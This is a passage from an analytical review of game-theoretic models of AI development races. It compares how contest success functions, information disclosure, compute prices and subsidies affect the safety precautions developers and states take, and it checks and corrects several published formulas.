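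The race in Armstrong and colleagues' model is an auction of this kind when enmity is 1. Capability acts as the valuation and performance as the bid, because a winner with capability x and performance k is left with a safety level of x − k. When capabilities are public, the leader has to match the laggard's highest possible bid, which is the laggard's entire capability, so the leader's safety equals the gap between their capabilities. When capabilities are private, the standard solution is to bid half one's valuation. This leaves a safety level of x/2, which matches the formula x/(1 + η).

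The pure equilibrium thus depends on the hazard rule as well as the contest success function. If developers also spent heavily on computing power to increase their speed, they would lose that money whether or not they won. A developer that fell behind might then do better to drop out, and the all-pay rule might no longer lead to a steady level of safety.

### An all-pay contest without the all-pay rule

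*The race for an artificial general intelligence* (Naudé and Dimitri, 2020) also describes its model as an all-pay contest. In the model, only the most competitive teams take part in a winner-takes-all race, and the paper concludes that the number of teams racing to build a general AI is unlikely ever to be very large. This resembles Hillman and Riley's result, but the contest success function is different. "All-pay" here means that every team loses what it invests in research. A team's chance of winning depends smoothly on its investment relative to everyone's, as in the ratio form, so the team that invests most can still lose.

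Weak teams can drop out under either rule, because losing teams don't recover their investment. But a team has to be weaker to drop out of a lottery contest than an all-pay one. Suppose two teams each value the prize at 1, and a third values it at 0.9. Under the all-pay rule, the third team stays out. In a lottery contest with sunk costs, the first two would invest 0.25 each if they were alone, and a third team gains by joining if it values the prize at more than their combined investment of 0.5. The team at 0.9 therefore competes, while a team at 0.4 would stay out.

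Bova and colleagues point out that Naudé and Dimitri do not discuss safety. Their model predicts how many teams will race and how much they will invest, but not how many precautions they will take. Naudé and Dimitri recommend taxing AI and using public procurement, in which governments commission the technology, to weaken the race and encourage cooperation. The case for these measures does not depend on assuming that the leader always wins, since a tax on the prize also reduces the incentive to invest under the ratio form.

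## Logistic races, in which a lead raises the odds

Under the all-pay rule, the developer that is ahead is certain to win, however small its lead. In a model published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in November 2023, Emery-Xu and colleagues replace this rule with logistic odds, in which a parameter m sets how much a lead raises the chance of winning. They keep the payoffs and the randomly drawn capabilities of Armstrong and colleagues. A lead of 0.1 in performance gives a developer a 62% chance of winning when m is 5 and a 73% chance when m is 10. When m is 100, the same lead makes winning almost certain, and the race is close to the all-pay limit.

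### The case for logistic odds

Emery-Xu and colleagues chose this form because research involves luck and because they wanted the size of a lead to matter. The atomic bomb projects involved plenty of luck. According to Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), German scientists mismeasured how well graphite slows neutrons and never corrected the mistake, so they had to rely on heavy water. The Allies repeatedly sabotaged its main source. Soviet scientists measured graphite correctly, but wrongly assumed that a graphite reactor would need enriched uranium.

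Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the size of a lead matters, and they cite scientists on the Manhattan Project and in the Soviet biological weapons programme who said they put performance ahead of safety partly because a rival might catch up.

Both are good arguments against the all-pay rule, but neither is a reason to prefer the logistic form to the ratio form, which also allows for luck and gives a bigger lead a better chance. The two forms differ on whether a lead of 0.2 improves the leader's odds as much between strong developers as between weak ones, and fear of being caught is consistent with either answer.

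Emery-Xu and colleagues also acknowledge the objection that the logistic form lacks decreasing returns to scale. They reply that winning is so important to a state that diminishing returns would hardly affect its behaviour, citing the United States' spending of over 4% of its federal budget on NASA from 1964 to 1966. That spending shows how much the country wanted to win the space race, but it is little evidence of how much each extra dollar improved its chances.

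### Three levels of information, with luck

As in the all-pay model, each developer's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ, and developers may know neither capability, only their own, or both.

If they know neither, both choose

s = min(1, μ / (2η[F(μ) − F(0)]))

Here F(c) is the probability that a rival's capability, adjusted for luck, is below c. Without luck, F(μ) − F(0) equals 1 and the formula reduces to the all-pay result, μ/(2η). Luck pushes some adjusted capabilities outside the range from 0 to μ, so F(μ) − F(0) falls below 1 and safety rises. With μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, each developer chooses a safety level of 0.80 in the all-pay limit and 0.95 when m is 6. When m is below about 4.8, both developers take every precaution.

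If each developer knows only its own capability, x, the published formula is

s(x) = min(1, ∫F(c)^η dc / F(x)^η)

where the integral runs from minus infinity to x. More capable developers are again the more careful ones, and without luck the formula becomes x/(1 + η).

If both capabilities are public, the two developers face the pair of first-order conditions from the worked race, which have to be solved numerically.

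Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that greater decisiveness always raises the risk in the first two conditions, unless the risk is zero. For public information, they prove only that the risk is higher in the all-pay limit than when m is close to zero. Between those extremes they rely on simulations, in which the risk mostly rises with m.

In a forum summary of the paper, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager use this result to explain why leading AI labs publish their capabilities and still invest in safety, which the all-pay model predicts close rivals would not do. They argue that even moderate uncertainty about the path of research makes cutting corners not worthwhile. In the worked race, at an enmity of 0.9, there is enough uncertainty for two equal developers to take every precaution only if m is below about 2.2. At that value, a developer that dropped all its precautions against a fully careful rival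 would raise its chance of winning from 50% to 90%, so the race can be quite responsive to speed and still be safe. But when m reaches 5, the risk is 56%.

### Whether luck makes disclosure safer

The paper's best-known result concerns disclosure. In an example with μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that private information is more dangerous than public information when m is below about 6, and less dangerous above that. They conclude that developers should reveal their capabilities early, while research is unpredictable, and that secrecy is safer near the end.

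Their explanation starts from the all-pay limit. When capabilities are public, the leader keeps its performance only just above the laggard's, so a small cut in safety has a large effect on who wins. A little luck weakens that effect, and both developers quickly become more careful. When capabilities are private, the winner usually finishes well ahead of the loser. A small cut in safety rarely changes the result even without luck, so adding luck should alter behaviour more slowly. On this account, public information is at least as dangerous as private information in the all-pay limit, but the danger declines faster as m falls.

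The example is a good test because the two conditions carry the same risk in the all-pay limit. For these values of μ and enmity, the limit formulas are

private risk = 1 − 2μ/(3(1 + η))

public risk = η/μ − η²/(3μ²)

and both give 49%. Any difference at a finite m therefore comes from luck.

The article also prints a general condition for public information to be the riskier of the two in the limit:

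μ > ((1 + η)³ + η²)/(3η)

At an enmity of 0.9, this inequality puts the threshold at 2.84, but the tie is at 1.44. The limit formulas show that the exponent should be 2. Even with that correction, the inequality gives the right threshold only when enmity is below about 0.62, because at higher enmity the tie occurs at a μ below 1 + η, where the private risk follows a different expression. The August 2023 draft by Emery-Xu and colleagues contains the same inequality, although a label on its graph of the example appears to mark the tie correctly.

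The private-information formula has a more serious problem when luck matters. Suppose μ shrinks to zero, so that every developer has the same capability. Then there is nothing to disclose, so all three conditions must carry the same risk. But with m at 5 and enmity at 0.9, the formulas for no information and public information both give a risk of 56%, while the private-information formula gives 70%.

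In the model, developers choose their safety before their luck is determined. That formula would be correct if they could see their luck first, as if it were part of their capability. Solving the first-order condition for the model as stated gives a much lower private risk. The table compares the two versions in the example, using approximate numerical solutions where no formula exists.

| Decisiveness | Neither known | Own capability known, published formula | Own capability known, first-order condition | Both public |
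|---|---|---|---|---|
| m = 3 | 0% | 28% | 12% | 18% |
| m = 6 | 5% | 43% | 35% | 44% |
| All-pay limit | 20% | 49% | 49% | 49% |

The published formula reproduces the reported crossover, with private information clearly riskier at m = 3 and nearly equal risk at m = 6. With the first-order condition, public information is riskier at both values. Luck also lowers the risk faster under private information, the reverse of the proposed mechanism. A developer that doesn't know its rival's capability has to consider a wide range of possible rivals, and luck widens the range of possible results further, so a small cut in safety gains it little. A developer that knows its rival is equally capable still gains a good deal from the same cut when m is 6.

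The example used to illustrate the advice to disclose early therefore does not support it, but two weaker conclusions still hold. When luck plays a large enough role, disclosure makes no difference because developers take full precautions whatever they know, as happens in this example at m = 1. In more decisive races, as under the all-pay rule, whether disclosure helps on average depends on how often developers are close in capability. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on any one model, including their own.

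The effect of disclosing information can also depend on the payoffs. In *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests*, Sorokin and Matros (2026) study contests in which both sides bear the cost of their effort whether they win or lose. They call the effect suppression when extra effort by the side that is ahead makes the other side's effort less effective, and empowerment when it makes that effort more effective. Disclosing information about costs lowers average effort under suppression and raises it under empowerment. The ratio form is always suppressive, and the logistic form is suppressive when the two sides are close. In the AI race, by contrast, developers that learn their own capability compete harder on average and the risk goes up, even though the odds are logistic. These developers bear the loss from reduced safety only if they win, so results about disclosure in ordinary contests may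 not carry over.

### Developers that choose what to disclose

Emery-Xu and colleagues treat the level of information as given, and suggest that future work could let competitors decide what to reveal. Real AI developers have some choice. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* notes that the capabilities of a firm's deployed models are public, while those of its internal models are often private.

*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding 2026) analyses one such choice. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Such a warning helps defenders fix the problem, but competitors may also learn from it that the developer has made progress.

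In Ding's model, a laboratory that has evidence of a dangerous capability decides whether to publish a warning. Such evidence is more common in advanced laboratories, so a rival that sees the warning raises its estimate of the sender's progress. The rival may then speed up its own research if it can still catch up. Advanced laboratories lose the most when a rival speeds up, so they have the strongest reason to withhold a warning. In Ding's numerical example, 18% of advanced laboratories with such evidence publish a warning, compared with 28% of less advanced ones, and the rival speeds up after 61% of warnings.

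Rewarding laboratories for reporting can increase the risk of an accident. A larger reward leads them to issue more warnings, but it also makes the rival more likely to respond to each one. In the example, a large enough reward makes the rival speed up every time, and the risk ends up higher than if nobody could issue warnings. Adding a confidential channel to defenders, with the same reward, cuts the share of public warnings that make the rival speed up from 61% to about 8%, and the reduction in accident risk grows more than sixfold.

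Ding does not use a contest success function, but the result depends on a closely related assumption, that the rival can still overcome the sender's lead. If the lead were too large, news of the sender's progress would discourage the rival. Under the all-pay rule, many leads are insurmountable. Under logistic odds, a laggard always has some chance of winning, though that chance may be too small to be worth pursuing when the gap is large and m is high.

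### Decisiveness in the atomic bomb project

Emery-Xu and colleagues use their atomic bomb example to show how decisiveness affects safety. In their example, decisiveness rises as estimates of the uranium needed become more precise. They argue that scientists on all sides kept publishing important results while decisiveness was low. Once it had risen, by 1942, the United States greatly increased its spending, and in 1945 it conducted the Trinity test despite Edward Teller's fear that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere.

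Their main source for this history is Ord, whose account only partly fits the story. Secrecy began before the estimates narrowed. Germany had a secret nuclear project by the end of April 1939, and that year the physicist Leo Szilard was pressing colleagues in the United States not to publish. Counting publication as a sign of caution is also odd, because a precaution in the model slows a developer down and makes its technology safer, whereas a scientist who publishes mainly helps rivals.

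The estimates did not improve as steadily as the argument requires. In July 1941 the British MAUD report put the cost of a plant able to make ten uranium bombs a year at $20 million. The American plants cost more than 40 times as much. Later forecasts were far better. The two types of bomb were ready within three days of each other, but Ord attributes this partly to a budget large enough to help whichever type fell behind catch up, and partly to coincidence.

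Politics explains much of the increase in spending. When the MAUD report reached the United States, the head of the American programme filed it away without showing it to his scientists. The Australian physicist Mark Oliphant flew over to find out why nobody had replied, and he and Ernest Lawrence then persuaded the US government to act. In the three years after the programme won major political support, it spent over a hundred times as much as in the three years before.

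Ord agrees that knowing a bomb was feasible made governments readier to invest. But a government may become convinced that a bomb can be built without learning anything about decisiveness, which is how much a small lead would improve its chance of being first. A shared rise in decisiveness also fits poorly with Germany giving up its bomb programme in 1942, just as the American one expanded.

The evidence on safety is mixed. Teller raised his concern in the summer of 1942, when decisiveness was supposedly already high, and his colleagues took the precaution of immediately doing further calculations, which convinced him and the others that the atmosphere would not ignite. But wartime secrecy ruled out external review, and Ord doubts that the check was good enough for a risk of that size. In 1954 the hydrogen bomb in the Castle Bravo test exploded with three times the force American scientists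 had calculated.

The effect of information about rivals is easier to see in this history. In 1943 some leading American scientists feared that Germany might use radioactive material to poison Allied food supplies, and began theoretical work on a similar weapon. They stopped after analysis suggested that Germany was unlikely to try it. Here a lack of information sped up dangerous work. But Ord thinks that Germany would very likely have expanded its bomb programme in 1942 if it had known how the American one was going.

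Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the 1950s as another case in which ignorance made a competitor reckless. The Soviet leader Khrushchev exaggerated the Soviet arsenal, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to catch up. In 1961 the United States learned that the Soviet Union had only four intercontinental missiles to its own 40. It still increased its arsenal to over 1,000 by 1965, though it should have slowed down if a wide and public gap calms a race.

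### A choice between pausing and racing

All these versions of the race let developers adjust their safety by small amounts. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (May 2026) instead has two states each choose whether to pause or race for superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every economically relevant task. A state that pauses keeps full safety, while one that races has a safety level of 0.85, which means a 15% risk of losing control if it wins. The paper bases the 15% on surveys in which 38% to 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

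A state's probability of winning is a logistic function of its performance lead, with decisiveness equal to 1/σ. Racing improves a state's performance by 0.15, the amount of safety it gives up. If two equally capable states compete and only one races while the other pauses, the racing state wins 82% of the time when σ is 0.1 and 68% when σ is 0.2.

Losing control costs C, so its payoff is −C. Suppose that the winner's advantage, W, is 1, so that a safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss nothing. If both states pause, each wins half the time and expects 0.5. A state that races against a pausing rival when σ is 0.1 expects

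0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C)

This is less than 0.5 once C exceeds about 1.59. When σ is 0.2, racing improves the odds less, and the threshold falls to 0.76. The same method gives the cost at which a state would pause even if its rival raced.

| Two equally capable states, W = 1 | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning for a state that races against a pausing rival | 82% | 68% |
| Pausing pays if the rival pauses | C above 1.59 | C above 0.76 |
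| Pausing pays even if the rival races | C above 8.86 | C above 2.16 |

These thresholds separate three of the paper's four outcomes. Below the lower threshold, both states race, which the paper calls Preemption. Between the two thresholds is the Trust outcome, where each state prefers to do what the other does, so they may both pause or both race depending on whether they trust each other. Above the higher threshold, both pause regardless, which the paper calls Safe Harmony.

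The fourth outcome, Subversion, occurs only when one state is more capable than the other. Suppose σ is 0.1 and one state leads by 0.2. If both pause, the laggard wins 12% of the time, but it can raise this to 38% by racing while the leader pauses. When C is between about 1.35 and 3.56, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard races.

The thresholds can be converted to the enmity scale used in the other models, because enmity equals W/(1 + C). A joint pause between equals is stable for enmity below 0.39 when σ is 0.1, and below 0.57 when σ is 0.2. More luck (a higher σ) therefore allows a stable pause between more hostile states, which agrees with the results of Emery-Xu and colleagues.

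The paper describes σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in the formula it affects only which state wins. The two states' chances of winning always add up to 1, so one of them is sure to succeed. A state that pauses can still win, which makes a pause in this model closer to careful development than to a ban. The thresholds would be different if both states could stop development completely, or if both might fail.

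Limiting states to pausing or racing also makes a pause look more stable than it would be if they could cut corners a little. When σ is 0.1 and C is 2, each state expects a payoff of 0.50 if both pause, and one that switches to racing expects only 0.45. But a state that accepted a 5% risk, instead of the 15% risk of a full race, would win 62% of the time and expect 0.53. If states can make small cuts to safety, a pause at this σ is stable only if C is at least 4, compared with 1.59 when the only alternative is a full race. When σ is 0.2, allowing small cuts raises the threshold from 0.76 to 1.5.

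The paper defends the restriction by arguing that governments make coarse decisions, and it suggests adding an intermediate option in future work. How much the restriction matters in practice depends on what inspectors can verify. They may find it easy to tell whether a country has stopped a large training run, but much harder to tell whether its developers have skipped a few safety tests.

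## Ratio-form and lottery races

Polborn uses the ratio form instead of logistic odds and assumes that the least restrained developer determines the risk for everyone.

### Why everyone matches the least restrained developer

In Polborn's race, each developer chooses the strength of its technology, x, from 0 to a maximum. Developers increase strength by loosening restrictions, for example by letting an AI system do more on its own. If the strongest technology in the race has strength x, the probability of a catastrophe is F(x). Nobody knows in advance what level of strength would cause a catastrophe, so F rises gradually.

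With a catastrophe worth −1, a safe loss 0 and a win πᵢ, developer i's expected payoff is

Uᵢ = [1 − F(x_max)]·pᵢπᵢ − F(x_max)

where pᵢ = xᵢ^α / Σxⱼ^α is its chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. If πᵢ is 0.1, the developer would accept a 1% risk of catastrophe for a 10% chance of winning.

A developer whose technology is weaker than the strongest one can improve its chance of winning by loosening its restrictions slightly. This doesn't change the risk, which depends only on the strongest technology. The developer therefore keeps loosening its restrictions until it has caught up. In any pure equilibrium, all developers have equally strong technology, however much they differ in their desire to win.

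This result comes from the hazard rule, so it holds under any contest success function that rewards strength, not only the ratio form. When only the winner's safety counts, as in the worked race, a leader and a laggard settle on different safety levels. The one exception in Polborn's race is a developer that places no value on winning, as in Compton's remark about Nazi slavery, because it gains nothing by catching up.

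A shared level of strength is stable exactly when the developer that most wants to win, the one with the highest π, would not gain by exceeding it. No developer wants to drop below the shared level, since that would worsen its odds without making anyone safer. Exceeding it adds the same risk whichever developer does it, but the improved odds are worth more to a developer with a higher π, so the developer with the highest π has the most to gain.

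### How much restraint can survive

Suppose two developers have equal strength and one of them increases its strength by 1%. Its chance of winning rises by α/4 percentage points. The probability of survival falls by ε%, where ε is what Polborn calls the survival elasticity:

ε(x) = x·F′(x) / [1 − F(x)]

Survival is worth 1 + π/2 to the developer, because it avoids a loss of 1 and keeps an even chance of the prize. The increase therefore doesn't pay if

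απ / (4 + 2π) ≤ ε(x)

where π belongs to the hungrier developer. For N developers, the left-hand side is (N − 1)απ / [N(N + π)].

Any equilibrium below maximum strength must satisfy this condition, but the condition is not always sufficient because it rules out only small increases in strength. With two developers and risk that rises linearly, it is also sufficient, because further increases in strength bring diminishing gains.

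Polborn's example has such a risk, F(x) = γx. The survival elasticity is then γx/(1 − γx), and the lowest risk that two developers can sustain is

R = απ / (4 + 2π + απ)

provided that completely unrestrained technology would carry at least that much risk.

| Power, α | π = 0.01 | π = 0.1 | π = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lottery contest) | 0.2% | 2.3% | 9.1% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 6.7% | 23.1% |
| 30 | 6.9% | 41.7% | 75.0% |
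| 100 | 19.9% | 70.4% | 90.9% |

If α is 3 and both developers have a π of 0.1, they can keep the risk at 6.7%. If one of them has a π of 0.5, the lowest sustainable risk is 23.1%, and the more cautious developer accepts that risk.

These figures are the lowest equilibrium levels of recklessness. Any higher level, up to the maximum, is also an equilibrium if all developers share it, because a developer that holds back alone only hurts its own chances. Polborn cites an argument by Hirshleifer that players in games like this would naturally coordinate on the best equilibrium. Rivals that don't trust each other might not, so the race could be much more dangerous than the table implies.

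### Small prizes in decisive races

As α increases, the left-hand side of the condition grows without limit, while the survival elasticity stays bounded because Polborn assumes that even unrestrained technology has some chance of being safe. So above some value of α, no level of restraint is stable and everyone chooses maximum strength. This holds for any positive π, so Polborn concludes that a decisive contest leads to extreme recklessness even if the prize is trivial compared with the catastrophe.

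The smaller the prize, the more decisive the contest must be to eliminate all restraint. If unrestrained technology carries a 50% risk, the survival elasticity in the linear example never exceeds 1, and all restraint disappears once α reaches (4 + 2π)/π, where π is the prize. For a π of 0.1, this threshold is 42, at which a developer that is 5% stronger wins 89% of the time. For a π of 0.01, it is 402, at which a developer that is 1% stronger wins 98% of the time.

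Compton eventually accepted a risk of about three in a million that the bomb would destroy the world. If he expected the bomb to improve the chance of winning the war by 10 percentage points, his π was about 0.00003, and α would have to exceed 130,000. So for very small prizes, the result applies only to contests that are practically all-pay.

It also assumes that strength has no cost. Polborn notes that a high enough cost would keep developers below maximum strength, whatever the value of α.

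### When the technology becomes safer

The formula for R does not include γ, the danger per unit of strength. So if safety research makes every level of strength less dangerous, the developers loosen their restrictions until the risk is back where it was.

This exact offset depends on the ratio form. Under the logistic form, the condition for stability becomes

mπ / (4 + 2π) ≤ F′(x) / [1 − F(x)]

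The right-hand side is now the extra danger from one more unit of strength, not from 1% more. With π = 0.1 and γ = 0.1, a ratio race with α = 3 and a logistic race with m = 4.5 both have a minimum risk of 6.7%. The table shows what happens as γ changes when the maximum strength is high enough not to matter.

| Danger per unit of strength, γ | Ratio form, α = 3 | Logistic form, m = 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
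| 0.08 | 6.7% | 25.3% |
| 0.10 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 0.12 | 6.7% | 0% |

When γ falls by a fifth under the ratio form, both developers increase their strength by a quarter, which leaves the risk unchanged. Under the logistic form, an extra unit of strength improves the odds as much as before but adds less risk, so both developers increase their strength by much more and the race becomes more dangerous. In this model, developers can undo the benefits of safety research by taking more risk, so the research appears useless under the ratio form and harmful under the logistic form.

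### The ratio form near zero

In Polborn's linear example, some risk always remains, for the same reason as in the worked race. If both developers took zero risk, either could win for certain by increasing its risk by any amount.

The value of a first small effort depends on the power. Polborn's formula for the marginal return implies that, for two developers, the slope of the chance of winning is

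αx^(α−1)X^α / (x^α + X^α)²

where X is the rival's effort. As x approaches zero, the slope grows without limit if α is below 1, approaches 1/X if α is exactly 1, and approaches zero if α is above 1. The table gives the chance of winning against a rival whose effort is 1.

| Effort | Ratio form, α = 0.5 | Lottery contest (α = 1) | Ratio form, α = 2 | Logistic form, m = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 26.9% |
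| 0.01 | 9.1% | 1.0% | 0.01% | 27.1% |
| 0.1 | 24.0% | 9.1% | 1.0% | 28.9% |
| 0.5 | 41.4% | 33.3% | 20.0% | 37.8% |
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 58.6% | 66.7% | 80.0% | 73.1% |

When α is at most 1, returns to effort diminish from the start. With α at 0.5, a developer that makes 1% of its rival's effort has a 9% chance of winning, so staying out would make little sense. When α is above 1, returns increase until the chance of winning reaches (α − 1)/(2α), which is 25% for α = 2, and diminish after that. A developer that is far behind then gains almost nothing from a small effort and needs a large one to have a real chance.

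These results matter for AI only if a developer can actually be at zero. A company that pauses research still has the models it has already built. Polborn's general model allows for this by including a range of strengths that are completely safe. Suppose that technology is safe up to a strength of b, and that each further unit adds a risk of γ. Two developers can then hold the risk at zero if

γb ≥ απ / (4 + 2π)

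With α = 3, π = 0.1 and γ = 0.1, this requires b to be at least about 0.71. If safe technology is that strong, a small increase in strength is proportionally too small to justify the danger. The ratio form therefore allows a safe race, but only if a fully restrained technology is useful enough.

### The price of compute

Strength is free in Polborn's race, but AI developers have to pay for the computing power, or compute, behind their systems. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study how its price affects safety. Each developer buys compute at a price r per unit and divides it between performance and safety. The chance of winning follows the lottery contest, printed as

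qᵢ := pᵢ / Σⱼ pⱼ

where q is the chance of winning and p is performance. Performance and safety depend on compute as follows:

p = B·X_p^β

s = A·X_s^a·p^(−θ)

X_p and X_s are the compute used for performance and safety, and the exponent a is the paper's α. The variable s is the odds that a developer does not cause a disaster, so s = 9 means a 90% chance of safety. A higher θ means better-performing systems are harder to make safe.

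The contest is a lottery in performance, so each developer's chance of winning equals its share of total performance. Performance is proportional to X_p^β, where X_p is the compute used for performance, so two equally productive developers compete in compute under a ratio form with power β. In the paper's first illustration β is 0.5, so a developer that uses twice as much compute for performance as its rival has a 58.6% chance of winning, compared with 66.7% under a lottery in compute.

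Jensen and colleagues couldn't solve the model with algebra, so they computed its equilibria. Their program starts with a guess for each developer's spending, then finds each developer's best response to the others' last choices, and repeats this until the choices stop changing. The process isn't guaranteed to settle, though they report that it works well in practice. They tested each claim at a finite number of parameter values and describe the claims as robust observations, not strict mathematical results.

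The paper's first claim is that, for identical developers, more expensive compute raises safety if and only if θ > a/β. (The paper's introduction states this backwards.) If a developer doubles its compute for both performance and safety, its safety odds change by a factor of 2^(a−θβ). When θβ is greater than a, the added performance makes safety harder to achieve by more than the added safety spending can offset, so cheaper compute makes the race more dangerous. If a and β are both 0.5, the threshold is θ = 1.

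That dividing line depends on the ratio form. Only proportions matter under that form, so when θ = a/β, cheaper compute increases both kinds of spending equally and leaves safety unchanged. Changing the power of the ratio form would change the risk but not the dividing line. Under the logistic form, where the size of the gap matters, cheaper compute shifts spending away from safety.

For example, suppose two developers each have a = β = 0.5, θ = 1, A = 100 and B = 1, the loss from a disaster equals the value of the prize, and each developer poses a separate risk. If compute costs 0.102 per unit, the risk of disaster is 4.7% in both the lottery contest and a logistic race with m = 1. Halving the price leaves the risk at 4.7% in the lottery contest but raises it to 6.1% in the logistic race. A regulator who used the published condition would conclude that the price of compute didn't matter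 here, but under logistic odds a higher price would reduce the risk.

The condition also depends on the formulas for performance and safety. Jensen and colleagues justify the power law for performance with experiments on how neural networks improve with compute. They acknowledge that far less research exists on how safety scales.

### Whom to subsidise

If the price of compute can differ between developers, a large enough subsidy to one of them makes the probability of a safe outcome as high as desired. The subsidised developer gets so far ahead that its rivals can hardly compete, so it can spend its cheap compute on safety. A smaller subsidy may make a safe outcome less likely. Jensen and colleagues note that the result assumes a fixed prize. If developers also valued performance for its own sake, or wanted advanced AI sooner, the leader would have a reason to keep investing in performance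 even without a serious rival.

For moderate subsidies, whether it is better to subsidise the more or the less productive developer depends on the hazard rule. If only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidising the more productive developer is better whenever θ is above −1, which includes every case in which performance makes safety harder. If every developer can cause a disaster, this is true only when θ is high enough. In some of the paper's examples, the safest policy is to subsidise nobody.

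Subsidising the more cautious developer is not always safest either. When only the winner's safety counts and one developer is much more optimistic about how easy safety is, subsidising its more pessimistic rival is safer. But when the developers differ in how bad they think a disaster would be, it is often better to subsidise the one that fears it less. The subsidy reduces the pressure on that developer to cut corners, and its more cautious rival won't sacrifice as much safety to keep up.

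In *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of the work, Jensen concludes that simply changing the price of compute does not look especially promising as a way to improve safety. Discounts for developers that pass a safety audit would probably work much better. The case for these discounts depends less on the contest success function because they reward safety directly.

### Racing at a loss

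In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) also have firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. The firms are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Speed improves a firm's chance of building AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of doom but slows AGI's arrival. Fudenberg and Koh describe the paper as adding market structure to the race model of Armstrong and colleagues.

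The paper identifies a critical market size above which the firms' expected payoff from achieving AGI turns from positive to negative. Firms in these larger markets race anyway because, as Dziuda explains in an account published by UChicago Harris (2026), a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so it might as well try to win. The researchers suggest that this could be why some AI leaders warn about AI's dangers while investing heavily in it, and why firms might want rules that bind the whole industry.

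Developers can also race at a loss in Polborn's earlier race. With two developers and a linear risk, each expects a negative payoff once α exceeds 2 + π. At π = 0.1 and α = 3, for example, each expects −0.02. Both would prefer to lose safely, but neither can guarantee a safe loss by holding back. Racing at a loss can happen under any contest success function that rewards speed strongly enough, not just the ratio form, as long as the losers also suffer from a disaster.

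Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but that their effect on the risk of doom, given that AGI arrives, changes sign at the critical market size. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, because they let firms spend more on safety as well as capabilities.

A simple lottery race, which is an illustration and not the paper's model, behaves the same way. Suppose a firm's chance of finishing in any month is proportional to the resources it puts into speed, so its chance of finishing first equals its share of the resources all firms put into speed. The probability that its AGI causes a disaster equals the fraction of its own resources that it puts into speed. A safe win is worth 1 to a firm, a safe loss is worth 0, and a disaster is worth −0.5 to every firm. Firms discount the future at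 a rate equal to the finishing rate of a firm with scarce resources that puts them all into speed.

| Number of firms | Risk with scarce resources | Risk with ten times the resources |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30.9% | 26.8% |
| 4 | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 8 | 35.8% | 36.7% |

Here, the effect of more resources on risk reverses at four firms. More resources make the race finish sooner, so firms discount its outcome less. With two firms, the expected outcome is good, so each becomes less willing to spoil it by rushing. With eight firms, the expected outcome is bad for all of them, so bringing it closer makes staying in the race less attractive and each firm more willing to gamble on an early win. A limit on computing resources would therefore reduce the risk among eight firms but raise it among two.

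UChicago Harris also reports that a firm can sometimes benefit from a credible commitment to go slower, because its competitors slow down in response. Whether this works in Polborn's race depends on α. With π = 0.1 and α = 30, the risk without any commitment is 42%. If one developer commits in advance to a strength that carries a 30% risk, its rival's best response is to accept only slightly more, 31%. The committed developer then wins only 21% of the time if there is no catastrophe, but its expected payoff rises from −0.39 to −0.30. When α is 3, a commitment to a 5% risk lowers the total only from 6.7% to 6.1% and leaves the developer that made it worse off. A moderate commitment helps in the more decisive race because a small lead is enough for the rival to win most of the time, so the rival has little reason to take much more risk.

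## Races measured in time

In Polborn's race, each developer picks the strength of its technology once. Real developers advance step by step and can see their rivals' progress before deciding whether to go on. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) models such a race between two players, who decide in each period whether to build the technology with the knowledge they have or wait until they understand it better.

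Two models from 2026 combine a race over time with a logistic contest. Fudenberg and Koh study when firms will stop, using a contest that compares levels of technology, while Gan studies how fast labs will go, using one that compares arrival dates.

### When to stop

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms start with equally advanced technology, and each advances by one unit per unit of time until it stops. A firm that has stopped cannot restart, but it keeps earning profits from what it has built. A disaster can permanently end both firms' profits, but only while at least one firm is still advancing. The hazard, or rate at which disaster arrives, depends on the more advanced of the two technologies.

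In their leading example, a firm's profit per unit of time is its share of a prize:

profit₁ = A·exp(βx₁) · exp(γx₁) / (exp(γx₁) + exp(γx₂))

Here x₁ and x₂ are the firms' technology levels. Better technology enlarges the firm's own prize at rate β, and γ is decisiveness. The hazard at level x is λ₀·exp(κx), so λ₀ is the starting hazard and κ is its growth rate. (In Gan's model, κ is decisiveness.)

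Suppose both firms have reached level t, and one considers going slightly further while its rival stays put. Its prize grows at rate β. Its share grows at the proportional rate γ(1 − share), which is γ/2 when the firms are level. Going further therefore raises all its future profits at a rate of β + γ/2, but exposes those same profits to a hazard of λ₀·exp(κt). The firm wants to stop when the two are equal:

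β + γ/2 = λ₀·exp(κt)

t = (1/κ)·log((β + γ/2)/λ₀)

If the starting hazard is above β + γ/2, the firm stops at once. The discount rate does not affect this threshold because the gain and the danger apply to the same stream of future profits.

The race cannot go past this level if each firm sees immediately when the other stops and both know that they are rational. If one firm stops at this level, its rival sees this and has no reason to continue alone, so each firm knows that it can end the race by stopping. Continuing would leave a firm worse off than stopping, even on the optimistic assumption that its rival advances no further.

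The lower bound is the level at which a firm would stop if its rival were stuck at level zero. That firm's gain from advancing would be β + γ/(exp(γt) + 1). The last firm to stop always has at least this much to gain, because a more advanced rival leaves it more of the prize to win.

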